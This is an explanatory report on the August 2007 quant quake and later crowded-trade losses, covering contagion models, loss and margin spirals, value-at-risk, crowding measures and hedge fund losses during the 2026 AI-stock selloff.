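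### Did market makers withdraw?

In their first study, Khandani and Lo attributed Thursday's losses to funds that cut their positions after Wednesday. In their second, they found that losses were much larger on Wednesday and Thursday than earlier in the week, although the link between factor ranks and turnover was no stronger, except for price momentum. They concluded that a shortage of buyers caused part of the increase in losses. They guessed that hedge funds acting as market makers had lost money on Monday and Tuesday, realised that much more selling was coming, and reduced their trading on Wednesday.

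The table shows the average return on each trade of the five-minute strategy, depending on how long the trader held the position.

| Date | Held for 5 minutes | Held for 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 1 August | +0.05% | +0.07% |
| Monday 6 August | −0.01% | −0.05% |
| Tuesday 7 August | −0.01% | −0.15% |
| Wednesday 8 August | −0.19% | −0.62% |
| Thursday 9 August | −0.10% | −0.26% |
| Friday 10 August | −0.04% | −0.43% |
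| Monday 13 August | −0.05% | −0.29% |
| Tuesday 14 August | +0.05% | +0.10% |

Normally a market maker who holds a position longer earns more, but in this period those who held for an hour lost more. On Monday and Tuesday a trader could already have seen that something was wrong and so had a reason to withdraw. But the strategy also lost money on Friday and the following Monday, when prices were recovering. A rapid recovery is also a trend, so a trader who bets against every five-minute move will lose money during it. The losses alone therefore don't show whether market makers were absent.

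Price impact is more direct evidence, but its timing doesn't fit well. It was already high and jumped further on Friday 10 August, two days after market makers had supposedly withdrawn, then stayed high until the end of the following week. Khandani and Lo present the withdrawal as a conjecture. Kane and Enos, who traded through the crisis, also say that short-term trading funds pulled back and that this made prices more sensitive to selling, but they give no trading records to support this.

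If the conjecture is right, some funds that did not own the same stocks as the sellers still made the crisis worse, because they stopped buying at about the same time.

### The missing seller

No one has publicly identified the fund that sold first. Khandani and Lo urge readers to be as sceptical of their account as they are. In 2007 they thought that some professionals already knew the answer. By 2008 they suspected instead that even those directly involved "may not have been fully aware of the broader milieu".

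Khandani and Lo also admit that the first sale may not have been forced. Several quantitative managers might have looked at the trouble in credit markets at the start of August and separately decided to borrow less, without knowing how many others held the same positions. Their sales would then have moved prices, causing losses elsewhere and leading other funds to sell. In this version, the crisis starts with several managers making the same sensible judgement about risk, without any of them needing to be in trouble. Khandani and Lo say it is "impossible to determine" from the outside which version is true.

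Kane and Enos write that if every quantitative fund makes a "modest, prudent cut" of 10% to its portfolio, "every quant is crushed". This can happen even if no two funds own identical portfolios, because each fund's holdings overlap with the industry's combined holdings. Kane and Enos could not tell whether the first sellers were reacting to poor returns from US stocks since April or raising cash after subprime losses.

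Khandani and Lo list the August 2007 returns of the Credit Suisse/Tremont indexes, which track hedge funds by type. Every category lost money, which they took as a hint that the common exposure extended beyond equity funds. However, equity market-neutral funds, which one would expect to suffer most, lost the least, at 0.39%. Managed futures funds, which trade contracts on assets such as commodities and currencies, lost 4.61%. Friday's rebound can explain the small loss at market-neutral funds, but monthly indexes are clearly a poor way to find out who was selling.

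Later research used data on actual positions. Chan and Tan's *Short Interest, Crowding and Liquidity Crises* used daily records of borrowed shares, which begin in July 2006 and cover about 1,100 North American stocks. Investors usually borrow shares to short them, so the records show which stocks short-sellers had bet against. Chan and Tan simulated buying stocks with little short-selling and shorting those with a lot. If short-sellers all cut their positions at once, their buying raises the prices of heavily shorted stocks, and their selling lowers the prices of the stocks they own. The simulated strategy should then lose money and later recover, as it did in August 2007.

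This is a better test than Khandani and Lo's because it starts from positions that investors actually held, but it still relies on prices to show that investors were closing those positions. The records do not identify the short-sellers, and Chan and Tan, who worked for an investment manager, could not connect the losses to any one fund. Average short-selling across their sample was highest in 2008, so any reduction in August 2007 did not last. Chan and Tan also cite Brown and colleagues, who used hedge funds' quarterly reports of the stocks they owned. Stocks in which hedge funds held large positions relative to daily trading fell further in periods of market distress. That supports the idea that crowded positions are dangerous, but the reports can't show who sold in a particular week, and they leave out short positions.

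In its recent article *Misplaced Anxiety?*, the quantitative investment manager Acadian still describes a forced sale by a firm with mortgage losses as "the leading theory". It cites the 2011 version of Khandani and Lo's study for this, so its agreement is not new evidence. Acadian also has a commercial reason to emphasise that the trouble began outside quantitative investing.

### Could different models have lost together?

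Overlapping holdings are a less obvious explanation for the losses at Renaissance's Medallion fund than for those elsewhere. In *Adversarial Attacks in Statistical Arbitrage*, a guest essay in the newsletter *The Diff*, Richard Dewey asks why one of the most successful quantitative funds in history lost money at the same time as much more ordinary ones. Medallion's monthly returns were almost uncorrelated with well-known factors, so it probably did not usually hold the same portfolio as other funds.

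Dewey suggests that Medallion bought the positions other funds were selling. In his account, a fund with a simple factor portfolio starts selling in mid-July, a little each day. The stocks fall until Medallion's more sophisticated models rate them as bargains, and Medallion buys them. The selling continues, and after a few weeks Medallion owns much of what the first fund used to own. By the second week of August it is losing money on those positions, and Simons, not knowing when the selling will end, begins to sell too.

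Dewey compares this to an attack on a machine-learning system. Spammers get past a filter by adding harmless words or misspelling suspicious ones, so their messages no longer resemble those the filter learned from. Weeks of forced selling similarly produced prices unlike those in Medallion's historical data, although no one was trying to deceive the fund.

Medallion traded fast enough to make this plausible. According to *Simons at Renaissance Cracks Code, Doubling Hedge Fund Assets* (2007), it turned over its holdings dozens of times a year, which implies that it kept a typical position for one or two weeks. That is long enough to accumulate another fund's unwanted shares over several days. Renaissance's institutional fund, which also lost heavily, kept positions for months or longer, so Dewey's mechanism fits it less well. That fund may simply have owned similar stocks from the beginning.

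Some of Khandani and Lo's results also fit Dewey's account. When a large fund sells for several days, their test strategy ends up owning the stocks being sold and loses money as prices keep falling. Their five-minute strategy earned more than usual in the last two weeks of July, presumably because sellers were paying more to trade quickly, and then lost money in August. A fund in Medallion's position could have gained and lost in the same way. Kane and Enos found that their slow-moving portfolio suddenly began to move with a three-day reversal strategy, which we would also expect if short-term traders had been buying what the slower funds were selling.

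Dewey is less convincing about who sold first. He names Goldman's Global Alpha fund, saying only that this was "widely reported", and gives no record of what Medallion bought. Only Renaissance's trading records could show whether Medallion already owned the falling stocks in mid-July or bought them from the funds that were selling.

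## How one fund's selling spreads to others: models from 2007 on

Economists can model how losses spread in August 2007 without knowing who sold first. Their models take the first sale as given and follow its effect on everyone who holds the same positions. In Khandani and Lo's example, several large funds buy odd-numbered stocks and short even-numbered ones. The rule is meaningless, but because they all follow it, they lose together when one of them closes its positions. A specialist who only shorted stocks with numbers divisible by ten would lose too, because the selling fund pushes up the prices of even-numbered stocks by buying them back. Khandani and Lo add that if a strategy is popular enough, closing a small part of one portfolio can "cascade into a major market dislocation".

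How many funds it takes depends on how much each one sells after a loss.

### Ten identical funds

Suppose ten funds hold identical portfolios, each with $1 billion of capital and $8 billion of positions, a leverage ratio of 8:1. Every $1 billion of positions that a fund closes moves prices 0.05% against the remaining holders. One fund loses money elsewhere and closes its whole portfolio.

That $8 billion sale moves prices by 0.4%. Each of the other nine funds loses 0.4% of $8 billion, which is $32 million, or 3.2% of its capital. To return to 8:1, each fund must close positions worth eight times its loss, or $256 million, and the nine together close $2.3 billion. Their sales move prices again and cause another round of losses and sales. Each round is about 0.288 times the size of the one before, so the selling soon dies out.

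Now suppose the market is thinner, and $1 billion of selling moves prices by 0.25%. The other funds' first round of sales is then 1.44 times the size of the original sale.

| Round | Sales at 0.05% impact | Capital left in each of the nine funds | Sales at 0.25% impact | Capital left in each of the nine funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sale | $8.0 billion | $968 million | $8.0 billion | $840 million |
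| 1 | $2.3 billion | $959 million | $11.5 billion | $646 million |
| 2 | $0.6 billion | $957 million | $13.9 billion | $466 million |
| 3 | $0.2 billion | $956 million | $13.0 billion | $345 million |
| 4 | under $0.1 billion | $956 million | $8.7 billion | $285 million |

In the thin market, the rounds of selling shrink only once losses have left the funds with little to sell. Each fund eventually loses about three-quarters of its capital, though real lenders would probably have stepped in long before that.

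The ratio of one round of selling to the last is

number of other funds × capital per fund × (leverage ratio)² × price impact

In the thin market, the ratio is 9 × $1 billion × 64 × 0.25% per $1 billion = 1.44. Selling dies out if the ratio is below 1, but above 1 it grows until the funds have shrunk enough to bring the ratio down. The ratio rises with the square of leverage because a fund with more leverage loses more of its capital when prices move and also has to sell more for each dollar it loses. At 4:1 leverage, the ratio in the thin market is only 0.36, and the nine funds lose about 6% of their capital instead of 75%. The ratio there reaches 1 at leverage of about 6.7:1, within the 4:1 to 10:1 range that Khandani and Lo thought common in 2007.

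The ratio is smaller when the funds' holdings only partly overlap. Suppose all ten funds own the stocks that make up half of each portfolio, and no other fund owns the rest. If the funds sell a little of everything, only half of each sale is in the shared stocks, and those stocks are only half of what the others hold. The ratio falls to a quarter of 1.44, or 0.36. But if the funds sell only the shared stocks, perhaps because those are the easiest to trade, the ratio falls only to 0.72. Two groups of funds with the same holdings can therefore face different risks if they sell different stocks first.

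Caccioli, Shrestha and colleagues (2012), in *Stability analysis of financial contagion due to overlapping portfolios*, found a similar threshold in a network of institutions that hold some of the same assets. They treated contagion as a branching process, in which each event causes some average number of further events. Their network was always stable below a critical level of leverage, and above that level the range of conditions that allowed a collapse grew with leverage. Spreading money over more assets made each institution safer but could make the system more dangerous, presumably because institutions then had more assets in common. In some conditions, contagion was rare but catastrophic whenever it happened.

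The ten-fund example assumes that funds adjust after every loss. *Understanding Financial Contagion* (2025), a review of such models, contrasts banks that sell part of their portfolios after losses with banks that do nothing until they are insolvent and then sell everything. Many real risk rules fall between the two. Suppose each fund in the thin market lets its leverage drift and returns to 8:1 only after it passes 10:1. If one fund closes its portfolio, the leverage of the other nine rises to 9.5:1, and none of them sells. If two funds close at once, the leverage of the remaining eight rises to 11.8:1, and they all sell in the same round, for a total of $20.5 billion. Because the smaller shock causes no further selling, a manager who had seen only small shocks might think the market was safe.

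Some researchers are now applying these ideas to AI. *Penalize the Common Trade* (2026) derives a stability threshold for portfolios chosen by machine learning, and *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) considers simultaneous selling by AI agents that manage people's savings.

### A rough estimate for August 2007

*When Everyone Runs for the Exit* (Pedersen, 2009) gives figures that allow a rough estimate of the ratio in the real episode. Lasse Heje Pedersen, then an economist at New York University, also drew on insights from AQR, a quantitative investment firm. He cites an estimate that quantitative managers held $300 billion to $400 billion of long and short stock positions by mid-2007. Prime brokers, the bank divisions that lend to hedge funds, estimated that the managers cut these positions by about half in August.

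Khandani and Lo's test strategy lost 6.85% from Tuesday to Thursday with two dollars of positions for each dollar of capital, so prices moved about 3.4% against its holdings. If closing half of all the positions caused a move of that size, and every fund had a leverage ratio of 8:1, each round of selling was about 2 × 3.4% × 8 = 0.55 times the size of the one before. Each dollar of initial selling would then have led to a little over one more dollar of selling by others. This would have been serious amplification, but not a runaway collapse. The estimate could easily be far off, because the test strategy is only a stand-in for the funds' holdings, their leverage varied, and price impact changed during the week.

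The prime brokers' estimate also suggests that many funds sold more than was needed to keep their leverage constant. A fund that followed the test strategy and returned to 8:1 leverage every night would have cut its positions by only a quarter by Thursday. Funds that cut by half must have had other reasons, such as fear, tighter risk limits or lenders who wanted more protection.

### Loss spirals and margin spirals

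*Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2009) also accounts for lenders. When a trader buys a stock with borrowed money, the lender accepts the stock as collateral but lends less than its full price. The trader must pay the difference, called the margin, from their own capital. A margin of 12.5% allows leverage of 8:1. If lenders raise it to 15%, the maximum falls to about 6.7:1, and a fund with $1 billion of capital and $8 billion of positions has to close about $1.3 billion of them even if it has lost nothing. If lenders did this to all nine funds in the example, the funds would have to close $12 billion in total.

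Brunnermeier and Pedersen distinguish two feedback loops. In a loss spiral, falling prices reduce traders' capital, so they sell, and prices fall further. This is what happens to the ten funds. In a margin spiral, lenders respond to price swings by raising margins, which forces more sales and causes bigger swings.

A lender that knew a stock had fallen only because someone had to sell in a hurry could safely lower the margin, because the stock it holds as collateral would probably recover. But a lender usually can't tell a hurried sale from bad news about the company, so it sets margins according to how much prices have moved recently. It therefore raises them just as traders are short of money.

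The model gives a formula for how far prices fall for each dollar that traders lose. In simplified form, it is 1/(k − l). Here k grows with the margin and with the willingness of other investors to buy as the price falls, and l measures the strength of the feedback from losses and rising margins. We can also write the formula as a series:

1/k + l/k² + l²/k³ + …

The first term is the direct effect, and each later term is one more trip around the loop.

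The two spirals together lower the price by more than the sum of their separate effects. Take k = 10 and suppose that each spiral adds 3 to l. Without either spiral, the price falls by 0.10 for each dollar lost. With one, it falls by 0.14, and with both, by 0.25. Each spiral alone adds about 0.04, but together they add 0.15.

A moderate loss can also make prices drop suddenly in a market that looked healthy. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's numerical example, an asset is worth $120 and the traders who normally keep the market liquid have $900 of capital. Two stable prices are possible, $120 and about $94. At the higher price, lenders see small price changes and set low margins, so the traders can buy enough to support the price. At the lower price, margins are too high for them to do this. If the traders lose $150, the higher price is no longer possible and the price drops suddenly.

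The evidence for margin spirals is stronger for 1987 than for the quant quake. In October 1987, the margin on a futures contract (a standard agreement to buy or sell later) on the S&P 500 rose from $5,000 to $15,000. By the end of the day of the crash, 13 of the New York Stock Exchange's specialist firms had no buying power left. In 2007, margins on the same contract rose after the quantitative funds' worst week, at the end of August and again in November. Lenders may have privately raised margins for individual hedge funds earlier, but those increases would not appear in the futures data. Brunnermeier and Pedersen mention the quant quake as an example of prices driven by traders' access to money, but they support this more with their model than with records of what lenders did that week.

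### Selling because someone else has to

In the models so far, funds sell only when a rule or lender requires it. Pedersen explains why a healthy fund might sell too. In his example, two traders each own eight shares of an asset that trades at $116, and each share sold lowers the price by $1. One of them loses money elsewhere and has to sell everything. If the other does nothing, the price falls to $108 and the forced seller gets an average of $112 a share.

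But suppose the healthy trader knows about the forced sale and sells at the same time. Their combined selling pushes the price down to $100, and each gets an average of $108 a share. The healthy trader then buys back his eight shares at an average of $104 as the price recovers to $108, and buys two more, which takes it to $110. He has made $4 on each of the eight shares, or $32, and the forced seller has lost $32 more than he would have if the other trader had done nothing.

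Pedersen argues that competition among healthy traders to buy the cheap shares prevents this only if they have enough spare capital to absorb everything the forced seller needs to sell. If they don't, the price has to fall eventually, so each of them gains by selling early and buying back later. The danger is greatest when most of the people who understand a trade already own it and few outsiders have the money and expertise to step in.

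Traders can have the same effect out of fear, without any plan to profit. A trader who expects others to sell may sell to avoid losing money as prices fall, and if enough traders do so, their expectation comes true. Pedersen also describes a risk-management spiral, in which rising volatility tightens traders' own risk limits, so they cut positions and make prices more volatile. A stop-loss order, an instruction to sell once the price falls to a preset level, has a similar effect.

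In his minute-by-minute data, a market-neutral portfolio of cheap and recently rising large US stocks fell in 90% of the ten-minute intervals on Tuesday 7 August and rose in 75% of them on Friday. Prices responding only to news would not have moved so steadily in one direction. The fall and partial recovery also resemble the path in his example. But forced sales, panic sales and sales by traders planning to buy back at lower prices can all produce this path, so the data don't show which of them occurred.

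### Why nobody can count the other holders

In all these models, the outcome depends on how many others hold the same positions, which traders can't observe directly. In the thin market with 8:1 leverage, each additional fund adds 0.16 to the ratio of one round of selling to the previous round. With six other funds, the ratio is 0.96 and the selling eventually dies out. With seven, it is 1.12 and the selling grows. A manager who knew her own capital, leverage and trading costs exactly might still not know whether the selling would die out or grow.

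In *Presidential Address* (2009), a lecture to the American Finance Association, the economist Jeremy Stein argues that the problem is worst for "unanchored" strategies, in which traders don't rely on their own estimate of what an asset is worth. If the same share trades for $50 in London and $52 in New York, traders who buy in London and sell in New York close the gap, and anyone can see when the opportunity has gone. A momentum trader, who buys stocks because they have risen, has no such guide. When other momentum traders buy the same stock, its price rises and the signal to buy gets stronger.

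Pedersen gives a theoretical reason why managers can crowd into the same stocks without copying each other. In the standard theory of investment, everyone who analyses the same data correctly ends up with the same portfolio, the one with the best return for its risk. Real managers' portfolios differ much more, but a stock that one manager holds long is still more often held long than short by another.

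Stein's second concern is that a fund choosing the best leverage for itself ignores the losses its forced sales would impose on others. If one of the nine remaining funds in the thin market cut its leverage from 8:1 to 4:1, the ratio would fall only from 1.44 to 1.32. That fund would give up half its return, and the selling would still grow. Stein suggests that capital regulation, such as a limit on leverage, may help in some cases.

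But regulators can't tell how strict a limit on each fund's leverage must be if nobody knows how many funds share a trade. In the thin market, 4:1 leverage is safe with nine other funds but not with 25 or more.

### Risk that traders create

Danielsson and Shin's *Endogenous Risk* (2002) is named for this kind of danger, which comes from the way people inside a system respond to events and to each other. Exogenous risk, by contrast, comes from outside the system, as an earthquake does.

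Their main example is the Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames in London. When it opened in June 2000, it swayed so violently that some people had to hold on to the rails, and it then closed for more than 18 months. Each person walking pushes slightly to the left with one foot and to the right with the other. When thousands of people walk at random, these pushes should cancel out, and the chance that everyone happens to walk in step is practically zero. But when the bridge moved a little, everyone adjusted their balance at the same moment, which pushed the bridge further and made them adjust again. In tests, the movement grew only slightly with up to 156 people on the bridge, but increased sharply with ten more.

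The pedestrians fell into step without agreeing to, because they were on the same bridge and reacted to its movement in the same way. In a market, overlapping holdings are like the bridge, and cutting positions after a loss is like the reaction. Removing either one brings the ratio in the ten-fund formula to zero. Similar judgements matter mainly because they lead funds to hold the same stocks or, as may have happened in early August 2007, to cut risk at the same time.

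Similar selling rules caused most of the damage in the crash of October 1987. Many institutions used portfolio insurance, a trading method that limits losses by selling shares as prices fall. Danielsson and Shin cite estimates that about $100 billion followed formal programmes of this kind, only about 3% of the market's value. After prices fell sharply in the middle of October, these programmes called for about $12 billion of sales, but the institutions had sold only about $4 billion by the weekend. About $8 billion of planned sales remained when the market opened on Monday 19 October. The institutions could disagree about which companies were good investments and still all sell, because portfolio insurance required each of them to sell after a fall.

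Danielsson and Shin contrast roulette with poker. Bets don't affect a roulette wheel, so a gambler can learn the odds from past spins, whereas the outcome in poker depends on what the other players do. Most risk models treat markets like roulette and estimate the odds from past prices. This works well enough on ordinary days, when people trade for different reasons and their trades roughly cancel, but it fails when many of them are selling for the same reason.

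A common risk measure is value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, for example on one day in a hundred. Many firms set a limit on it. If the estimated volatility of a portfolio doubles, its value-at-risk doubles, so a firm at its limit has to halve its positions even if it has lost no money. *Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2010) describes the result as a loop in which traders act on the risk they perceive, and their actions help determine how risky the market actually is.

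Estimates of value-at-risk are also less exact than they look. Daníelsson (2008), in *Blame the Models*, estimated it for $1,000 of IBM shares using five common methods and three lengths of price history. The results ranged from $17.70 to $32.60, with no good way to choose between them. This uncertainty is a nuisance for a single firm but could help the market, because firms with different estimates reach their limits at different times. Firms that all used the same risk model and data would lose that protection.

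### The 25-standard-deviation remark

Goldman's chief financial officer, David Viniar, told the *Financial Times* in August 2007 that the firm had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". In *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated how often losses of different sizes would occur if returns followed the normal distribution, or bell curve. A loss of at least two standard deviations would occur on about one trading day in 44, one of at least five about once in 14,000 years, and one of at least 25 about once in 10¹³⁵ years. Some newspapers had reported a frequency of once in 100,000 years for a 25-standard-deviation loss, which was far too high.

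Even the smaller loss of Khandani and Lo's test strategy looks impossible by this reasoning. *WARNING* (2010) puts the strategy's three-day loss at seven standard deviations and calculates that it should happen once in 6.4 billion years, which is longer than the Earth has existed.

An error in Goldman's risk model is a much better explanation than bad luck. Even someone who had been 99.9999% sure that the model was right should conclude that it was wrong after an event it made this improbable, because almost any other explanation is more likely.

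The obvious defence is that real returns have "fat tails", meaning that extreme moves happen much more often than the bell curve implies. Statisticians often model market returns with a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. Under that distribution, a daily loss of 25 standard deviations would happen about once in 300 years, which is very unlucky but not absurd. Dowd and colleagues reply that the odds would still be hopeless even if the true probability were 10¹⁰⁰ times higher than under the bell curve, but this distribution raises it by much more than that.

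Several such days in a row are much harder to explain. If each day were independent, two in succession would happen about once in 20 million years, even with these fat tails, so the days can't have been independent. The ten-fund example shows how losses on successive days can be linked. Suppose the daily returns on the funds' positions normally have the same standard deviation as the test strategy's had in 2006, about 0.26% of the value of the positions. In the thin market, the original sale moves prices by 2%, and the next two rounds move them by 2.9% and 3.5%. If each round takes a day, the funds lose about 8, 11 and 13 standard deviations on three consecutive days, with no news about any of the companies they own.

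Khandani and Lo call it "disingenuous" to say that a strategy works except during 25-standard-deviation events. In their view, either returns have extremely fat tails or volatility changes over time and sometimes jumps. The funds' way of choosing stocks may still have been sound, but their risk models may have failed because they ignored the effect of so many funds using similar strategies.

Pedersen's portfolio lost about 25% in four days, more than 30 standard deviations according to a commercial risk model. He argues that the size of the loss is evidence of its cause. Risk models are fitted mostly to periods when news about companies drives prices, so a loss this large means that something else was driving them, in this case selling pressure.

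Viniar said afterwards that the experience "makes you reassess how big the extreme moves can be". Allowing for bigger moves would help, but a fund could do so and still miss the main point, which is that their size depends on how many others hold the same positions. Viniar's successor, Harvey Schwartz, was still using similar language in January 2015, after Switzerland's central bank stopped holding down the value of the franc and the currency soared. Business Standard's *Fat-tailed statements* reported that he spoke of a "20-plus standard deviation move". The central bank's policy had kept the franc calm, so its past volatility was a poor guide to what would happen when the policy ended.

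## Measuring crowded trades, and later losses at quant funds, 2010 to 2026

Nobody can see all the funds in a crowded trade, but crowding may show up in prices. If many funds buy the same stocks in the same weeks, those stocks should move together more than their businesses would explain.

### Comomentum

*Comomentum* (Lou and Polk, 2022) applied this idea to momentum trading. Momentum is a likely place for a crowd to form unnoticed because, as Stein argued, buying strengthens the signal to buy.

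The stocks that rose most last year might include an airline, a maker of dental equipment and a chain of pet shops. These businesses have little in common, so if their shares rise and fall together week after week, one explanation is that the same traders are buying all three because they have gone up.

At the end of each month, Lou and Polk rank US stocks by their return over the past year, leaving out the latest month. They keep the top tenth (the winners) and the bottom tenth (the losers), and take each stock's 52 weekly returns from that year. They remove the part of each return that the stock's industry and three common factors (the whole market, company size and cheapness) can explain. Then they calculate the correlation between what is left and the average for the rest of the stock's group. Comomentum is the average of these correlations:

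comomentum = ½ × (average correlation among winners + average correlation among losers)

Lou and Polk measure winners and losers separately because some momentum traders, such as mutual funds, buy winners but cannot easily short losers. From 1965 to 2011, comomentum averaged 0.092 and ranged from 0.037 to 0.241. It tended to be high after momentum had done well and when hedge funds had more money to invest, as expected of a measure of crowding.

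Lou and Polk adjusted comomentum for the market's recent return and volatility, then sorted the months into five equal groups by the result. To see what high values predicted, they followed a portfolio that bought the winners and shorted the losers.

| Comomentum when the portfolio was formed | Average monthly return, first year | Average monthly return, second year | Days with a loss above 1%, first three months |
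|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 0.88% | 0.24% | 8.4% |
| Second | 0.68% | −0.22% | 7.9% |
| Third | 0.71% | −0.43% | 10.1% |
| Fourth | 0.67% | −0.90% | 14.1% |
| Highest fifth | −0.18% | −0.84% | 22.5% |

Over two years, the portfolios formed when comomentum was highest returned over 25 percentage points less than those formed when it was lowest. The high-comomentum portfolios had gained more during the ranking year, and after four years the two groups' total gains were similar. We would expect this pattern if a crowd had pushed prices too far and they later reversed.

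Common news about the companies could also produce correlated returns, so Lou and Polk looked for cases where the effect should be absent. Comomentum had no predictive power from 1927 to 1964, when institutions owned few US shares. After 1980, the gap in monthly returns between the highest and lowest fifths was 1.42 percentage points among stocks with high institutional ownership and 0.54 points among the others.

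The same calculation gives the opposite result for cheap stocks, which earned higher returns after periods when they moved together strongly. Buying a cheap stock makes it less cheap, so the signal weakens as the crowd grows. A high reading is therefore a bad sign for momentum traders but a good one for value investors, and interpreting it correctly requires knowing which strategy the crowd is following.

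### Why the measures give little warning

Comomentum would give poor warning of a week like the one of 6 August 2007. It uses a year of returns, so a rush into the same stocks over a few weeks barely changes it. In the first year after the portfolio was formed, momentum did clearly worse only when comomentum was in its highest fifth. A manager who left momentum as soon as the reading was high could have missed profits, because a faster version based on six months of returns still earned 2.21% (after adjusting for the three factors) in the month after the highest readings.

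Lou and Polk identify high points in comomentum during the technology boom and the 2008 financial crisis, but not in the summer of 2007. In 2008, comomentum rose partly because investors were selling financial stocks that had already fallen, so it rose during the crisis rather than before it. The highest fifth contains only 113 months, many of them consecutive, so it reflects few episodes. The result still holds when either the technology boom or the crash of 2008 and 2009 is left out.

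A more direct approach is to look at orders. Every purchase is also a sale, which makes the idea of a crowded trade slightly paradoxical. *Zooming In on Equity Factor Crowding* (2020) therefore tests whether the balance of market orders, which trade at once at the best available price, leans the way a factor's followers would be trading. Based on the estimated price impact of these trades, the paper concludes that simple factor investing is "close to saturation", meaning that the cost of trading alongside so many others takes up most of the profit.

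*Model-Free Market Risk Hedging Using Crowding Networks* (2023) measures crowding from funds' holdings. It builds one network from the stocks that funds hold more of than a benchmark does and another from those they hold less of. In each network, a stock scores highly if it is linked to other high-scoring stocks, and its crowding score is the difference between its two scores. From 2014 to 2022, the most crowded fifth of stocks did worse than the rest. But the most and least crowded groups both contained the smallest and most volatile companies, so the scores partly reflect size.

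None of these measures includes leverage, which determined whether the ten-fund example ended in a collapse or a modest loss, so even a perfect count of the holders would not be enough to gauge the risk.

### Bad years and bad weeks, 2018 to 2025

Funds that followed well-known factors did poorly from 2018 to 2020. At the end of 2019, *Zooming In on Equity Factor Crowding* described these strategies as in a fairly severe drawdown, a fall from their peak, after a decade of large inflows. Crowding was a popular explanation. *Radical Complexity* (2021) finds it plausible for strategies that bet on prices returning to normal, but reports "no smoking gun". It also suggests that some crowding may help momentum traders, since later buyers push up the prices of what earlier ones own. The long drawdown looks more like factors doing badly, perhaps because too much money was following them, than like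 a forced sale. A forced sale would probably have ended in a rebound like that of 10 August 2007.

March 2020 looks more like 2007. In A-Team Insight's *When Correlation Breaks*, a report on a panel of practitioners, one speaker recalls that quantitative equity funds had crowded into fast-growing, high-quality companies and bets on calm markets. When the pandemic hit, all their factors fell together, so holding several gave no protection. Market-neutral funds also turned out to be exposed to the market, because their preference for high-quality companies behaved like a bet on it.

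The same funds lost again when drug companies announced vaccines in November 2020, as the travel, energy and other cheap stocks they had shorted led the rally. The news changed what those companies were worth, which can explain the losses without forced selling. Funds probably did sell together in March, but that account is one practitioner's recollection, without trading data to support it.

In June and July 2025, many quantitative funds lost a little on most days for several weeks, while the kind of speculative stocks they tend to short rallied. Funds buying back their shorts may have added to the rally. But slow losses with an obvious source in one group of stocks suggest a factor doing badly more than many funds suddenly leaving the same trades.

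### The AI-stock losses of 2026

In 2026, hedge funds with different strategies began to lose money on the same days. The common element was shares in companies that make AI chips or build and power data centres. *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026) reports Goldman Sachs figures for the three main types of equity fund (stock pickers, systematic funds and multi-manager funds). Between the Covid crash and the end of 2025, there was no day on which all three fell more than 0.8%. In 2026 there were three, on 4 February, 28 July and 15 October. The October case is borderline, because the article gives stock pickers' loss that day as 0.9%, while 许 (2026), in *今年第三次！对冲基金重现“疫情以来罕见同步暴跌*, also using Goldman data, gives 0.5% at the close.

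At least one sale that year was forced. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) describes the liquidation of positions at Situational Awareness, a fund that held widely owned AI stocks with fourfold leverage. It attributes moves of more than 30% in most AI stocks over two weeks to many holders selling together. The fund's leverage and popular holdings make that explanation likely, but investors were also changing their minds about these companies, and the size of the moves doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

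From 8 to 14 October, hedge funds sold AI stocks on five consecutive trading days, which undid all their net buying since the start of 2025. By 10:30am on 15 October, Goldman's momentum portfolio was down 3.4 standard deviations. The stocks that hedge funds most often owned were falling and those they most often shorted were rising, as happens when funds close both their long and short positions. 许 reports that systematic funds had made money on 14 October and were up 21.7% for the year. On 15 October they lost about 1%, a fall of 3.7 standard deviations.

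A week later, on 22 October, stock pickers fell 1.4%, systematic funds 1.3% and multi-manager funds 1.9%, according to Goldman figures in 金融界's *高盛：全球对冲基金遭遇疫情以来最广泛回撤* (2026). It was the first time since the pandemic that all three types fell by more than 1%.

Market-neutral funds lost more than the market in October, as they had in the worst days of 2007. The research firm PivotalPath's index of these funds fell 2.48% while the S&P 500 fell 0.87%, according to Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn’t Escape the AI Slump in October*. But the losses were much smaller than in 2007. Goldman's systematic funds lost 3.6% in all of October, less than Kane and Enos's portfolio lost on 8 August 2007 alone. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds slash leverage at fastest pace since March amid October losses* reports that funds bought healthcare, property and consumer stocks while they sold technology,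 and describes this as selective rotation rather than indiscriminate selling.

Peter Callahan, who covers technology stocks at Goldman, thought July's losses came from funds clearing out their positions, while October's came with real doubts about whether companies could keep financing their spending on AI. If he is right, July's losses were more like the quant quake, and a quick rebound was less likely after October's.

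The whole market fell in November, which makes the comparison with 2007 even weaker. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer worst weekly losses since April 2025 amid AI selloff* puts the average hedge fund's loss at more than 3% in the week to 20 November, when the Nasdaq Composite fell 10% and the chipmaker Nvidia 23%. A fund that owned more than it had shorted would have lost money that week even without crowded trades.

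Shared selling rules did add to the pressure. Hedgeweek's *Hedge fund leverage hits five-year low amid AI selloff* reports Goldman's estimate that commodity trading advisers, funds that mostly follow price trends, had sold about $57 billion of shares in a month. These funds sell because prices have fallen, whatever their managers think of AI companies, much as portfolio insurers did in 1987. Goldman based the estimate on a model of how the funds behave, not on their trading records.

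Hedge funds started buying US shares again in the last week of November as the market rebounded, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds return to buying US equities after month-long selloff*. The Haidar Jupiter fund had the month's most striking loss, falling by about a third. 金融界's *巨亏33% 对冲基金Haidar遭遇史上最惨烈的月份* (2026) attributes the loss more to the fund's bets on commodities, especially diesel, than to the crowd's retreat from AI.

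### What changed after 2007

Funds seem to use less leverage than in 2007, when Khandani and Lo thought 4:1 to 10:1 was common among quantitative funds. In mid-October 2026, leverage was 3.1:1 across all of Goldman's hedge fund clients and about 4.5:1 in the equity portfolios of multi-manager funds. The overall average includes stock pickers, so some quantitative funds probably borrow much more. In the ten-fund example, reducing leverage from 8:1 to 4.5:1 would cut the ratio of each round of selling to the one before by about two-thirds. Tripling the capital in the same trade would cancel that reduction.

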